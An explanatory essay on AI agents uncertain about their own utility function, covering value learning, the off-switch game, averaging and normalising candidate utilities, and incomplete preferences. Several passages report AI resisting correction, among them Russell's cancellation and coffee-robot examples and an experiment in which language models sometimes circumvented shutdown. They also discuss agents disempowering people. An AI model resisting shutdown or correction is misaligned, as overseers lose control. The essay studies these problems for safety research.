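# Can an AI be uncertain about its own utility function, and how does that change what it does?

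## What it means not to know one's own utility function

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, so that an agent (anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them) can rank outcomes and weigh risks. AI researchers use utility functions to state what a machine should achieve. Usually the designer supplies the function and the machine looks for actions that score well on it. Some researchers have studied machines that have to pursue a utility function they do not know. Such a machine starts with a probability distribution over several candidate functions, a condition called utility uncertainty, and has to work out from evidence what it is trying to achieve.

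Suppose a program books hotels for a woman named Alice, and the town she is visiting has two rooms left, one in a guesthouse on a quiet street and one in a hotel beside the station. If Alice cares mostly about sleep, her utility function might give the guesthouse 10, the station hotel 4 and no room 0. When both bookings are sure to go through, the program needs only the ranking to choose between them. The sizes of the numbers matter when a booking might fail, for example because the guesthouse tends to lose reservations. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 50% chance of the guesthouse, with no room otherwise, is therefore worth 5, which is better than a certain room at the station hotel, but a 30% chance is worth only 3, which is worse.

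*Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) describes the usual way to set these numbers. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any other outcome is the lowest probability at which the person would swap it for a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. On a scale of 0 to 10, Alice's 4 for the station hotel means that she would just be willing to swap it for a 40% chance of the guesthouse and a 60% chance of the worst outcome.

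Alice is the program's principal, the person whose utility function it is meant to serve. The program has never interacted with her, and she may want sleep or a short walk to an early train. Value learning means building an AI that learns such things from evidence instead of being told what to maximise. The idea predates most of the worry about advanced AI. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, was already writing in 2003 about software that makes decisions for a user while holding a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions.

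### Why leave the goal open?

The case for deliberately making an AI uncertain about its utility function comes mainly from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls the ordinary approach, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it, the "standard model" of AI. He objects that people can seldom write down an objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective will defend it.

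Suppose Alice's employer tells the program to minimise the price, and the program books a dormitory bed forty kilometres away. Alice sees the booking and reaches for the cancel button. A cancelled booking is worse than a kept one by the only measure the program has. If it can predict the cancellation, it has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by choosing a non-refundable rate before she looks. It would have this reason even without malice or a built-in urge to survive. In Russell's stock example, a robot sent for coffee has to avoid being switched off because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off. His real-world example is the software that selects content on social media. Nobody asked this software to change people, but he argues that it learns to make them more predictable clickers because its objective is clicks.

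Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Uncertainty is only one proposed way to achieve it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists three others: make the agent indifferent to whether it is corrected, keep it from ever learning that correction is possible, or have it prefer being shut down. Uncertainty differs from these in why the agent accepts correction. An agent that is unsure what Alice wants, and believes that she knows, can treat her reaching for the cancel button as evidence about the hotel. The off-switch game formalizes this reasoning in a small model where a machine can act, stop or let the human decide.

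Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* condenses the proposal into three principles:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can.
2. At the start it does not know what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

An earlier version of the principles, in conference slides by Russell (2017), used "values" where the book uses "preferences", and called behaviour the best source of information instead of the ultimate one. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* stresses that the principles are guidance for researchers and developers, not laws to be typed into a machine.

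Russell finds it odd that AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the state of the world in the 1980s but mostly went on treating the objective as certain. Boutilier's work is one exception, and in the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot had already published a theory of decision-makers who are unsure of their own utility. But Cyert and DeGroot were modelling a person with unsettled tastes, while Russell is designing a machine that serves somebody else. Being unsure of one's own utility can describe either situation, and at least one other.

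### Three situations under one name

In the situation Russell has in mind, the agent has a fixed goal that depends on a fact it does not know. The booking program's goal is "whatever Alice wants", but the program does not know what she wants, much as it might not know the guesthouse's phone number.

A goal can depend on unknown facts without involving anyone's preferences. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent whose utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to learn a model of the world, then find what corresponds to John Smith in that model, and then what corresponds to his health. The description may match nothing in the model, in which case the goal has no content. The goal "whatever Alice wants" carries the same risk, and wants are harder to locate in a model than health is.

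In a second situation, the designers train a system that acts on some goal, but they do not know which. The agent itself need not be unsure of anything. This can happen because a utility function does not have to be inside the machine. Russell himself took this view in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, written with Devika Subramanian in the 1990s, where the utility function is external to the agent and defines the designer's problem, and only some agents represent it explicitly. Much of the theory of value learning assumes instead that the utility function is inside the agent. *What is ambitious value learning?*, for example, stipulates an AI that maximises an explicitly represented utility function, and says openly that it does not defend this assumption. A developer who trains a neural network has no such component to inspect.

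An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues illustrates this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes it in simplified form. The researchers gave language models a series of tasks and warned them partway through that starting the next task would lead to a shutdown. Some of the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Most of the models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank the user's. That is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a system that ranks its instructions as intended. The behaviour fits a goal of finishing tasks, but it also fits a habit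 of treating every obstacle as part of the puzzle, and an observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone which explanation is right.

In the remaining situation, a familiar one for humans, an agent has dispositions of its own but is unsure of them or describes them badly. Alice may not know whether she likes guesthouses until she has slept in a few. Houlding, building on Cyert and DeGroot, models a decision-maker who has an unknown parameter in her own utility function and learns about it by trying things. Mathematically, this looks much like the booking program's position, except that the unknown fact is about the agent itself.

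That resemblance may be only partial. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, separate uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about one's values, and argue that working out one's values is more than collecting facts. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each thinks the choice is between splitting it and fighting over it. On reflection they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so dividing it that way suits them both. Neither began with a list of candidate utility functions that distinguished the seeds from the rind, so they had to draw that distinction themselves.

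London and Mohseni prove that this kind of reflection has strictly positive expected value if it takes no time or other resources and two further conditions hold. The agent must not expect reflection to raise or lower its valuation of an option on average, and must think it possible that two ways of carrying out the option differ in value. Suppose Alice rates "the guesthouse" at 7, and reflection might reveal that she would rate a garden room at 9 and a street room at 5. If she is equally likely to get either room, the average is still 7, but after reflecting she can ask for the garden room. The larger of two unequal numbers always exceeds their average, so she should expect to gain by reflecting first. If each round of reflection takes a fixed amount of time or other resources and the gains shrink, she should stop once the next round would gain her less than those resources are worth to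 her.

An AI could be in this position too. A model might tell users that it puts comfort first while consistently choosing bookings by price. We would need experiments to find out how well a trained model knows its own values.

All three kinds of ignorance can occur in a single system. Suppose developers try to build a model whose goal is "do whatever Alice wants", but training produces one whose goal is "do whatever gets Alice to click *approve*", and the model describes itself in the developers' words. The model is unsure what Alice will approve of, the developers are wrong about its goal, and its self-description is wrong too. Careful reasoning about Alice's tastes can't correct the developers' mistake or the model's self-description. Across the field, I think much of the scepticism about Russell's programme arises because its principles describe a goal worth having but not how to get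 a trained network to have it.

Most formal work nevertheless studies an agent whose goal is fixed but unknown to it. Wängberg and colleagues treat the utility of an action as a random variable whose value the human sees and the robot does not. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a chess-playing agent assigns probabilities to possible utility functions, one of which is the true one, and uses its rewards as evidence about which positions are good. The set-up has hardly changed since. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies assistance games, in which a human and a machine share one utility function, and again only the human observes the parameter that determines it.

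These models also assume that the person has a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure *which* utility function a person has is different from being unsure *whether* the person has one. An agent that divides its belief among a thousand candidate functions for Alice is still certain that one of them is correct. If her preferences are too unstable or conflicted to fit any function, all the candidates are wrong, and the agent has given that possibility zero probability.

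### How an agent can be unsure of what it maximises

An obvious objection is that an agent cannot be uncertain about its own utility function, even if its designers describe it that way. On this view, whatever the agent maximises must be built into it, because otherwise it could not compare two actions.

The objection is right that an agent whose goal points at an unknown fact is certain of its top-level goal, but wrong about what follows from that. The booking program is certain that it should do what Alice wants, but uncertain what she wants. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* gives a deliberately silly example of an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 in worlds where Oswald shot Kennedy and 10 in worlds where Kennedy shot Oswald. The agent knows its one utility function perfectly, but it doesn't know how much this piece of cake is worth, because that depends on a historical fact. The booking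 program is in the same position, with Alice's taste in hotels as the unknown fact. This kind of utility uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty about a part of the world that determines the score.

The first clear formula for such an agent is due to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Daniel Dewey was looking for an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which a machine maximises a reward signal. As LessWrong's *Value learning* recounts, his objection was that maximising the reward can come apart from achieving what the reward was supposed to stand for. His value learner instead picks the action with the highest value of

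Σ over futures of P(future | action) × [ Σ over candidates of P(U | future) × U(future) ]

A "future" is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, from its first moment to its last. P(future | action) is the probability that this history comes about if the agent takes the action now. U is one candidate utility function, and U(future) is the score it gives to that history. P(U | future) is the probability that U is the right candidate, given all the evidence in that history. The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for one future, and the outer sum averages the results over all possible futures.

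In the hotel example, suppose one candidate is the sleep-loving Alice from before, who gives the guesthouse 10 and the station hotel 4, and the other is an Alice with a train to catch, who gives them 2 and 9. The program assigns the first a probability of 60%. If it books at once and learns nothing more, the guesthouse has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and the station hotel 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0. A third option is to read Alice's notes from earlier trips, which will reveal her taste for certain, and then book. In 60% of futures the notes show a light sleeper, so the program books the guesthouse and scores 10. In the other 40% they show a commuter, so it books the station hotel and scores 9. The expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. It is higher because P(U | future) uses the evidence the program *will* have in each future, not only what it has today.

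As Boutilier had pointed out for this whole family of methods, the decision that comes from averaging depends on how the utility functions are written down. If the commuter's numbers are multiplied by ten, she still makes the same choices, including among gambles. But the station hotel now scores 38.4 against 14 for the guesthouse, so the program's immediate booking switches to the station hotel. The method needs a common scale for the candidate functions, and Dewey's formula does not supply one.

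The formula also answers the objection more exactly, because its inner sum is a single number for any complete history. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which writes the same double sum with reward functions in place of utility functions, uses this to define one combined reward function over histories. The agent's value is the expectation of that function. So a value learner does maximise something fixed, and it could in principle compute it from the first day. The rule for turning evidence into a conclusion about Alice is fixed in advance, and the designers have to provide it as P(U | future). If that rule treats a cancelled booking as accidental, the program will keep booking the wrong hotel even though its calculations are correct.

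## When uncertainty changes behaviour and when it does not

A value learner like Dewey's weighs its candidate utility functions by the evidence it will have. If it will never receive more evidence, the weights don't change, and the agent behaves as if it were certain of its goal.

### Without evidence, only the average matters

Suppose an agent has 100 units of wire, and one unit makes either one paperclip or one staple. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its principal wants paperclips and a 40% chance that she wants staples, and nothing it can do will tell it which. Let both candidate utility functions be linear for now, so that each simply counts items of the right kind. If the agent makes x paperclips and 100 − x staples, its expected utility is

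0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x

Suppose an agent has enough wire for 100 paperclips or staples, and is 60% sure that its utility is the number of paperclips and 40% sure that it is the number of staples. Each paperclip adds 0.6 to expected utility and each staple adds 0.4, so the agent makes 100 paperclips, for an expected utility of 60. Splitting the wire 60 to 40 to match the odds would give only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. An agent that was certain about paperclips, or only 51% sure, would also make 100 paperclips.

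The general result takes one line of algebra. Let p_i be the probability that U_i is the right utility function, and P(o | a) the probability that action a leads to outcome o. Then the expected utility of a is

Σ_i p_i × [ Σ_o P(o | a) × U_i(o) ] = Σ_o P(o | a) × [ Σ_i p_i × U_i(o) ]

Both sides contain the same terms, added in a different order. The bracket on the right is the average of the candidate utility functions, which is itself a single function of the outcome, so the agent ranks its actions exactly as an agent certain of that average would. This reordering works only if P(o | a) is the same whichever function is right. That stops being true once evidence arrives, because an agent that follows the evidence will tend to produce different outcomes depending on which function is right.

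The result also holds for agents that act over many steps. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that sees some of a person's behaviour, predicts her reward function and then acts on the prediction without learning anything further. The paper proves that a policy is best on average under an uncertain reward function exactly when it is best under the mean reward, as long as total rewards are bounded. A designer of such a system can therefore train it to predict the mean and discard the rest of the distribution.

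As in the cake example, the unknown is a fact about the world. Suppose someone has written either "paperclips" or "staples" on a slip of paper and sealed it in an envelope. Call the word on the slip i and everything else about the world w, and define V(w, i) = U_i(w). A world with 30 paperclips and 70 staples then has a V of 30 if i is "paperclips" and 70 if i is "staples". The agent knows V completely and is unsure only of i, so every theorem about decisions under ordinary uncertainty applies to it.

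An agent may hedge if each extra item is worth less than the last. Suppose each candidate function takes the square root of the number of items, so that 100 of the right kind are worth 10 and 25 are worth 5. The agent now maximises 0.6√x + 0.4√(100 − x). The best split satisfies x/(100 − x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, or about 69 paperclips and 31 staples. Its expected utility is 7.21, against 6 for paperclips alone. But the hedge comes from the square roots, because an agent that was certain its principal liked both products, and that had this same weighted sum as its utility function, would divide the wire the same way.

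Averaging opposed reward functions can even cancel out the goal. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to output whole numbers under two reward functions. One rewarded an odd number if the last number in the prompt was odd and an even number if it was even, and the other rewarded the reverse. The rewards cancelled, so the network learned nothing from standard training.

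Their alternative draws several answers, takes the best score under each candidate reward function, and averages those scores. If exactly one answer is right, with a 60% chance that it is "paperclips" and a 40% chance that it is "staples", their formula has the system answer "paperclips" 60% of the time with two draws and about 55% with three. They also tried the method on a language model solving mathematics problems, with four reward functions that favoured correct answers of different lengths. Standard training produced mostly answers of middling length, while the new objective produced all four lengths with no loss of accuracy. Taking the best of several answers makes sense if someone who knows the right reward function will choose among them after the system has acted, as a user might choose among drafts, and the objective in effect assumes this.

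### What an answer is worth

Now suppose the agent can ask its principal which product she wants. Asking uses up c units of wire, and she answers truthfully, so the agent can put all its remaining wire into the right product. With linear utilities, asking is worth 100 − c and guessing is worth 60, so the agent should ask whenever c is below 40. With square-root utilities, asking is worth √(100 − c) and the hedged guess is worth √52, or about 7.21, so the agent should ask whenever c is below 48.

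The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the utility a decision-maker expects, before seeing the information, to get from a decision, and raises it if the information might change the decision. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two unpublished pages in the 1920s.

The wire example shows how the proof works. Suppose the agent can't ask but can read an old memo for free, and the memo names the right product 80% of the time. Each cell below is the 100 items the agent would make times the probability that the product on the left is the right one *and* the memo names the product at the top.

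| | Memo names paperclips | Memo names staples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Make staples | 8 | 32 | 40 |

An agent that decides before reading has to choose a row, and the better row adds up to 60. An agent that reads first can choose the better cell in each column, which gives 48 + 32 = 80. The best cell in a column is at least as large as the cell that any fixed row has there, so reading first can't have the lower total. In symbols, where g(k, j) is the cell for result k and action j,

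Σ_k max_j g(k, j) ≥ max_j Σ_k g(k, j)

The two sides are equal when one row is best in every column. This would happen if the memo were right only 55% of the time. The paperclip cells would be 33 and 27 and the staple cells 18 and 22, so the agent would make paperclips whatever it read. Reading the memo would change its beliefs but would be worth nothing. With square-root utilities, the same memo is worth a little under one unit of wire, because the best way to split the wire changes with every change in belief.

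Even an agent that is very uncertain about its goal, and expects to become less so, has a reason to behave differently only if it expects to learn something that would change its choice.

Good's theorem has two conditions. The first is that the test must not spoil the thing it tests, as when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms recalls, lights a match to make sure it is dry. The second is that the agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes's rule and then take the best action. A learner whose questions change the principal's wishes violates the first condition. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine deferring to a human may well violate the second.

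### Keeping options open

Bending wire into paperclips uses up the wire. Suppose the principal's answer will arrive tomorrow, and getting it takes no utility from the agent. With linear utilities, an uncut coil is then worth 100 today and 100 finished paperclips are worth 60. The difference of 40 is the coil's option value, which is what the agent gains by being able to decide later. An agent that can wait will therefore avoid irreversible acts, even ones it thinks are probably right, unless it would lose more than 40 units of utility by waiting.

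Option value depends on the chance of learning something. If the agent has only a 25% chance of learning the answer, waiting is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 = 70, so the option value falls to 10. If it will never learn the answer, the option value is zero, and an agent that loses anything by delay should start bending wire at once. The option value is also zero if the agent can straighten paperclips again without loss, because it can make them now and still change course later.

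The value of an answer also shrinks as the agent learns. With linear utilities, a full answer is worth 100 times the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong. That is 50 units at even odds, 40 when the agent is 60% sure, and 1 when it is 99% sure. An agent that starts out cautious will therefore become bolder as it gets answers, which is rational given its beliefs. Whether this is good for the principal depends on whether the agent's confidence is justified.

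This caution doesn't extend to everything the agent does. The agent is slow to choose between paperclips and staples, but more wire is better under both candidate utility functions. If somebody tries to take half the coil before the agent gets its answer, the agent stands to lose 50 items of the right kind, whichever kind that is. It therefore has as much reason to keep the wire as an agent with no doubts would, unless it takes the attempt as evidence about what its principal wants.

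### Can the agent's own choice be evidence?

An agent that infers its utility function from behaviour can also observe its own behaviour. Suppose it is 60% confident that its function values paperclips, so it makes them. An agent with that function would do the same. Should it therefore treat its own choice as evidence that paperclips were right? If it did, it could become certain without hearing from its principal.

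If the agent chose to make paperclips based only on its beliefs, that choice shouldn't change its 60% belief about the word in the envelope. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the agent would have made paperclips whichever word was in the envelope.

The answer is different if the right function can affect the choice in some other way. Alice, the hotel guest, may find out that she likes guesthouses by noticing how often she books them. Her tastes shaped the bookings before she had any opinion about her tastes, so the bookings are evidence of what she likes. A trained network might be able to learn about its own goals in the same way.

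An agent like this runs into trouble if it counts its own choice as evidence before it has acted. Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good the world is likely to be *given that* the agent takes it. Suppose the agent believes that whichever product it picks has a 90% chance of being the right one. Then paperclips and staples each have an expected utility of 90, so the agent no longer prefers paperclips, and whichever product it makes will seem to have been the right choice. Causal decision theory avoids this by holding fixed the probabilities of facts that the agent cannot influence, such as the word in the envelope. Paperclips therefore still have an expected utility of 60, and staples 40.

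Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails under evidential decision theory, using a variation on Newcomb's problem. An experimenter has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars. An evidential reasoner takes the opaque box alone, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. If he is offered a free look inside first, he declines, because after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and that would be a sign that the box was empty. So anyone who builds an uncertain agent in the hope that it will value information needs to consider which decision theory it follows.

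### Finding a common unit

All the sums so far assume that a paperclip under the paperclip function is worth as much as a staple under the staple function. If a programmer multiplies the staple function by ten, the agent compares 0.6 × 100 = 60 with 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 and makes only staples, so its choice flips as it did in the hotel example. The most it would give up for an answer falls from 40 units to about 13.

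An agent that counts both products equally and is 87% sure of staples would behave the same way, because the calculation uses only probability multiplied by scale. So we can't predict the agent's choice from its being "60% sure" of paperclips until someone has fixed the unit for measuring utility. Boutilier used the axioms of decision theory to work out when averaging over possible utility functions gives sensible decisions.

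Philosophers face the same problem with moral uncertainty, where a person divides her belief among ethical theories that have no common unit of value. One proposal rescales each theory's utility function so that its best and worst options are one point apart. Another, variance normalisation, rescales each function to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean) across the options. Either method cancels the programmer's factor of ten, so the agent chooses paperclips again.

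Both methods make the unit depend on which options are available, and this has odd results. Suppose the agent can make either 100 paperclips or 100 staples, with nothing in between. After range normalisation, paperclips score 0.6 and staples 0.4, so the agent makes paperclips. Now suppose it can also throw 100 existing paperclips into a furnace, which neither candidate function favours. The paperclip function then runs from −100 to 100, so making 100 paperclips covers only half its range and scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Staples still score 0.4, so the agent switches to staples because of an option it would never take. Variance normalisation produces the same switch.

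A designer could normalise over all possible outcomes instead of the available options, but the scale would then depend on how finely she divided up the outcomes. The Alignment Forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison: outcomes, strategies and utilities* adds that defining utility over outcomes creates a vast number of functions whose differences could never affect what the agent does. If the agent must choose between an action that leads to a known world and one that leads to a lottery over many worlds, its choice depends only on the value of the known world and the expected value of the lottery.

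Normalising also erases real differences in the stakes, which is a worse fault, at least for a machine serving one person. Alice might be mildly fond of guesthouses, or she might be dangerously allergic to the guesthouse's cats. Giving both candidate utility functions the same variance treats the allergy as no more important than the fondness. It would be better to find something that every candidate version of Alice values equally, such as an hour of her time, and measure everything else against that. But this requires knowing something about Alice that her choices may not reveal.

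Bargaining can combine the candidate functions without a common unit. Each function gets a delegate whose bargaining power matches its probability. Under John Nash's standard solution, the delegates maximise x^0.6 × y^0.4 for x paperclips and y staples, which gives 60 paperclips and 40 staples. Multiplying the staple function by ten does not change this split. But the outcome depends on what each delegate would get if talks failed. If the staple delegate would get 20 staples without a deal, the split would become 48 to 52. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that voting parliaments and several other ways of combining objectives each contain the exchange-rate problem in some form.

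### Preferences that leave some options unranked

Eckersley has a more basic objection to averaging candidate functions, which is that it gives the agent a complete ranking of outcomes. He argues that no complete ranking is acceptable for systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as allocating scarce medical care.

Eckersley's evidence comes from population ethics, mainly from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One theorem includes three conditions that each sound reasonable. The first is that adding people whose lives are worth living, while making everybody else better off, does not make a population worse. The second is that for a sufficiently large unequal population, there is an equal one of the same size that is at least as good. The third is that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, of people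 whose lives are barely worth living. Together with one further condition, these produce a cycle in which each population is at least as good as the one before, yet the first is better than the last. Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because their judgements already contain the conflict.

He proposes two ways to build uncertainty into the objective. The first is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that breaking a cycle this way means leaving at least two of its comparisons open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. The second is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking must violate at least one comparison in a cycle of n, so the comparisons' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/n or more. In a cycle of four, the system must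 assign a probability of at least 25% to violating some principle that people hold strongly.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, and that uncertain ones will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. These conjectures are hard to reconcile for agents that maximise expected utility. The wire agent, if it expects no evidence, behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of the average, and that average is open-ended too. If the certain agent would disempower people, so would the uncertain one. The exception might cover this case, since anybody who can take the wire threatens both objectives, but it would then also cover most of the people an AI might want out of its way.

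The conjectures are more plausible for agents that follow other rules, such as those Eckersley suggests. A system might take the action most likely to be best only if that action's probability of being best leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. If the margin is 30 percentage points, the wire agent asks, because its two probabilities, 60% and 40%, are only 20 points apart. It would ask even if asking lowered its expected utility. The safety here comes from a rule its designers imposed, and the uncertainty only determines when the rule applies.

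Benavoli and colleagues argue that safety requires uncertainty, incomplete preferences and a strict priority for shutdown. In their model, a human tells a robot some of her preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate her utility function. It can carry out a proposed action, do nothing or leave the decision to her. If she makes mistakes and the robot is certain of its estimate, it never leaves the decision to her, because it expects her mistakes only to make the outcome worse. Uncertainty is therefore necessary, though not sufficient, for deference to a fallible human. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred.

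Benavoli and colleagues begin their case for incomplete preferences by noting that developers usually require annotators to pick one of two language model answers. Suppose a woman cares about both paperclips and staples but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If she is forced to choose between a 70–30 split and an even one, she may answer differently on different days. A robot that fits a single utility function to her answers will treat the inconsistency as error, and if it is confident in that function, it will overrule her. Benavoli and colleagues show that if she is rational and can say the options are incomparable, and the robot represents her preferences with several utility functions at once, then no other choice is clearly better than leaving the decision to her.

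The priority for shutdown is meant to prevent many small rewards from outweighing obedience. Suppose a robot gets 1,000 points for obeying a shutdown instruction and up to 100 for each task it finishes. With eleven tasks left, it could get up to 1,100 points by disobeying. A bigger bonus for obeying only raises the number of tasks required, and an infinite one erases the differences between tasks, because infinity plus 3 is no more than infinity plus 2. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use lexicographic preferences, under which the robot compares its options by obedience first and considers the tasks only to break ties. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, which means that no number of finished tasks can make up for disobeying.

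Strict priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing could not drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a death. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. But almost anything a robot does might slightly change the chance that it receives a shutdown instruction and carries it out. If it ranks options first by that chance, exact ties will be rare, so its tasks will hardly ever affect its choice. It would need to ignore differences below some threshold, and choosing that threshold again raises the question of how much obedience is worth.

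In this proposal, incomplete preferences may affect behaviour for longer than uncertainty does. Averaging several complete utility functions gives one complete function, so ordinary utility uncertainty has no effect once there is nothing left to learn. Preferences with several dimensions can still leave options unranked at that point, and the agent then needs another rule to decide what to do. The robot in Benavoli and colleagues' model takes no action when its options are incomparable. Eckersley lists doing nothing as one possible rule, along with asking for supervision, choosing at random, treating the options as equally good, and looking for a clearly better one. If ignoring its principal is among the unranked options, an agent that chooses at random may do so, while one that asks for supervision stays under it.

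## How humans know their values and how an AI gets its own

Alice wants a quiet room because she is tired. She doesn't need a theory of who she is to want one, and she would still want one if she found out that she had a different father. The booking program has no preference about rooms until it has worked out who its user is and what she likes. If it discovered that the account belonged to Bob, who likes to be near the station, it would look for a room there instead.

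In the strongest version of the contrast, a person's values motivate her directly, whatever she believes about anyone else, while a value learner's goal is a description whose details it has to infer from evidence about another mind. People who draw this contrast often add that humans know what they value. Alice and the value learner can both be wrong about which hotel is quiet. The value learner can also be wrong about whether Alice wants quiet, but it is hard to see how Alice could be.

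Some human wants also describe their object without identifying it. A father buying a birthday present wants to give his daughter something she will like, and he may have to ask her friends what that is. Someone who wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, has a goal as open as the program's. But people also have many wants that are already specific, while a pure value learner has only the open kind.

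### How well do people know what they want?

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the idea that a person knows her own mental states in a way that nobody else can, without inferring them from her behavior. The idea is most plausible for desires she feels at the moment. For example, she can know that she is thirsty without examining what she has done.

It is less plausible that people know the reasons for their choices. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. People usually failed to notice, and many then explained why they had picked a face they had actually rejected.

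Moral judgements may work similarly. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) draws on the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about an adult brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, using two kinds of contraception. Most people say at once that this was wrong, but the reasons they give, such as birth defects, don't fit the story. Haidt concludes that people usually construct their moral reasoning after reaching a verdict. If he is right, Alice can report her verdicts accurately and still be wrong about what produces them.

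Self-deception makes it even harder for people to know their own values, because they can have a motive to misread themselves. A man who gives to charity only when his colleagues are watching may sincerely believe he does it for the poor. More introspection is unlikely to help, and his colleagues may know this part of his values better than he does.

People may not have some preferences until somebody asks about them. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72% of people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, 78% of another group preferred the gamble. Many psychologists infer that people construct some of their preferences on the spot, using whatever the question brings to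 mind.

Moral uncertainty is a more familiar kind of ignorance. In one of Haidt's examples, abortion feels wrong to many people when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. They may go back and forth until one side feels right, and then stop. Sotala points out that the order in which someone considers such dilemmas could then affect the moral views she ends up with, because an intuition she decides against in one case may be weaker in the next.

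### What is a human value?

Sotala argues that defining a person's values by what she would choose, as economists often do, leaves out too much. In one psychological test, a child points at one of two trays and gets the treats from the *other* tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, even though they understand the rule. An observer who recorded only the outcomes would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without suppressing the other.

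A record of choices also gives little help when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. The new rule did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. Someone who knew that people had favoured the old rule, but not why, couldn't have predicted that they would accept this change.

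Sotala's alternative borrows from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes the reward an agent gets now from the *value* of a state, meaning the reward it can expect from there on. He proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the person has come to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain may store part of this value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a thought. Affect also spreads from one concept to another, much as value does in a learning program. For example, a man who fears snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then grow anxious whenever somebody might invite him to one.

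An AI that used this definition would find out what rewards a person, map the feelings attached to her concepts, and use the map to rank outcomes. It would also apply her values to its own actions, so it would not rewrite her brain to make her easier to please if she would disapprove. Sotala says his framework doesn't yet make new predictions or fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. He also calls his decision to focus mainly on liking rather than wanting a preliminary conjecture. But if the definition is even roughly right, a person can have a value without being able to put it into words.

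### Is there a utility function to know?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes human values as fuzzy. He doesn't assume that humans know their utility function, or that watching them for long enough would pick out a single one. He distinguishes this fuzziness from uncertainty. An observer with perfect knowledge of physics, logic and human brains would know which room Alice booked last year, but that knowledge might still not settle the exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable futures. Armstrong expects an AI to draw that boundary much as an image classifier learns to separate cats from dogs, by using examples to find patterns that people can't describe.

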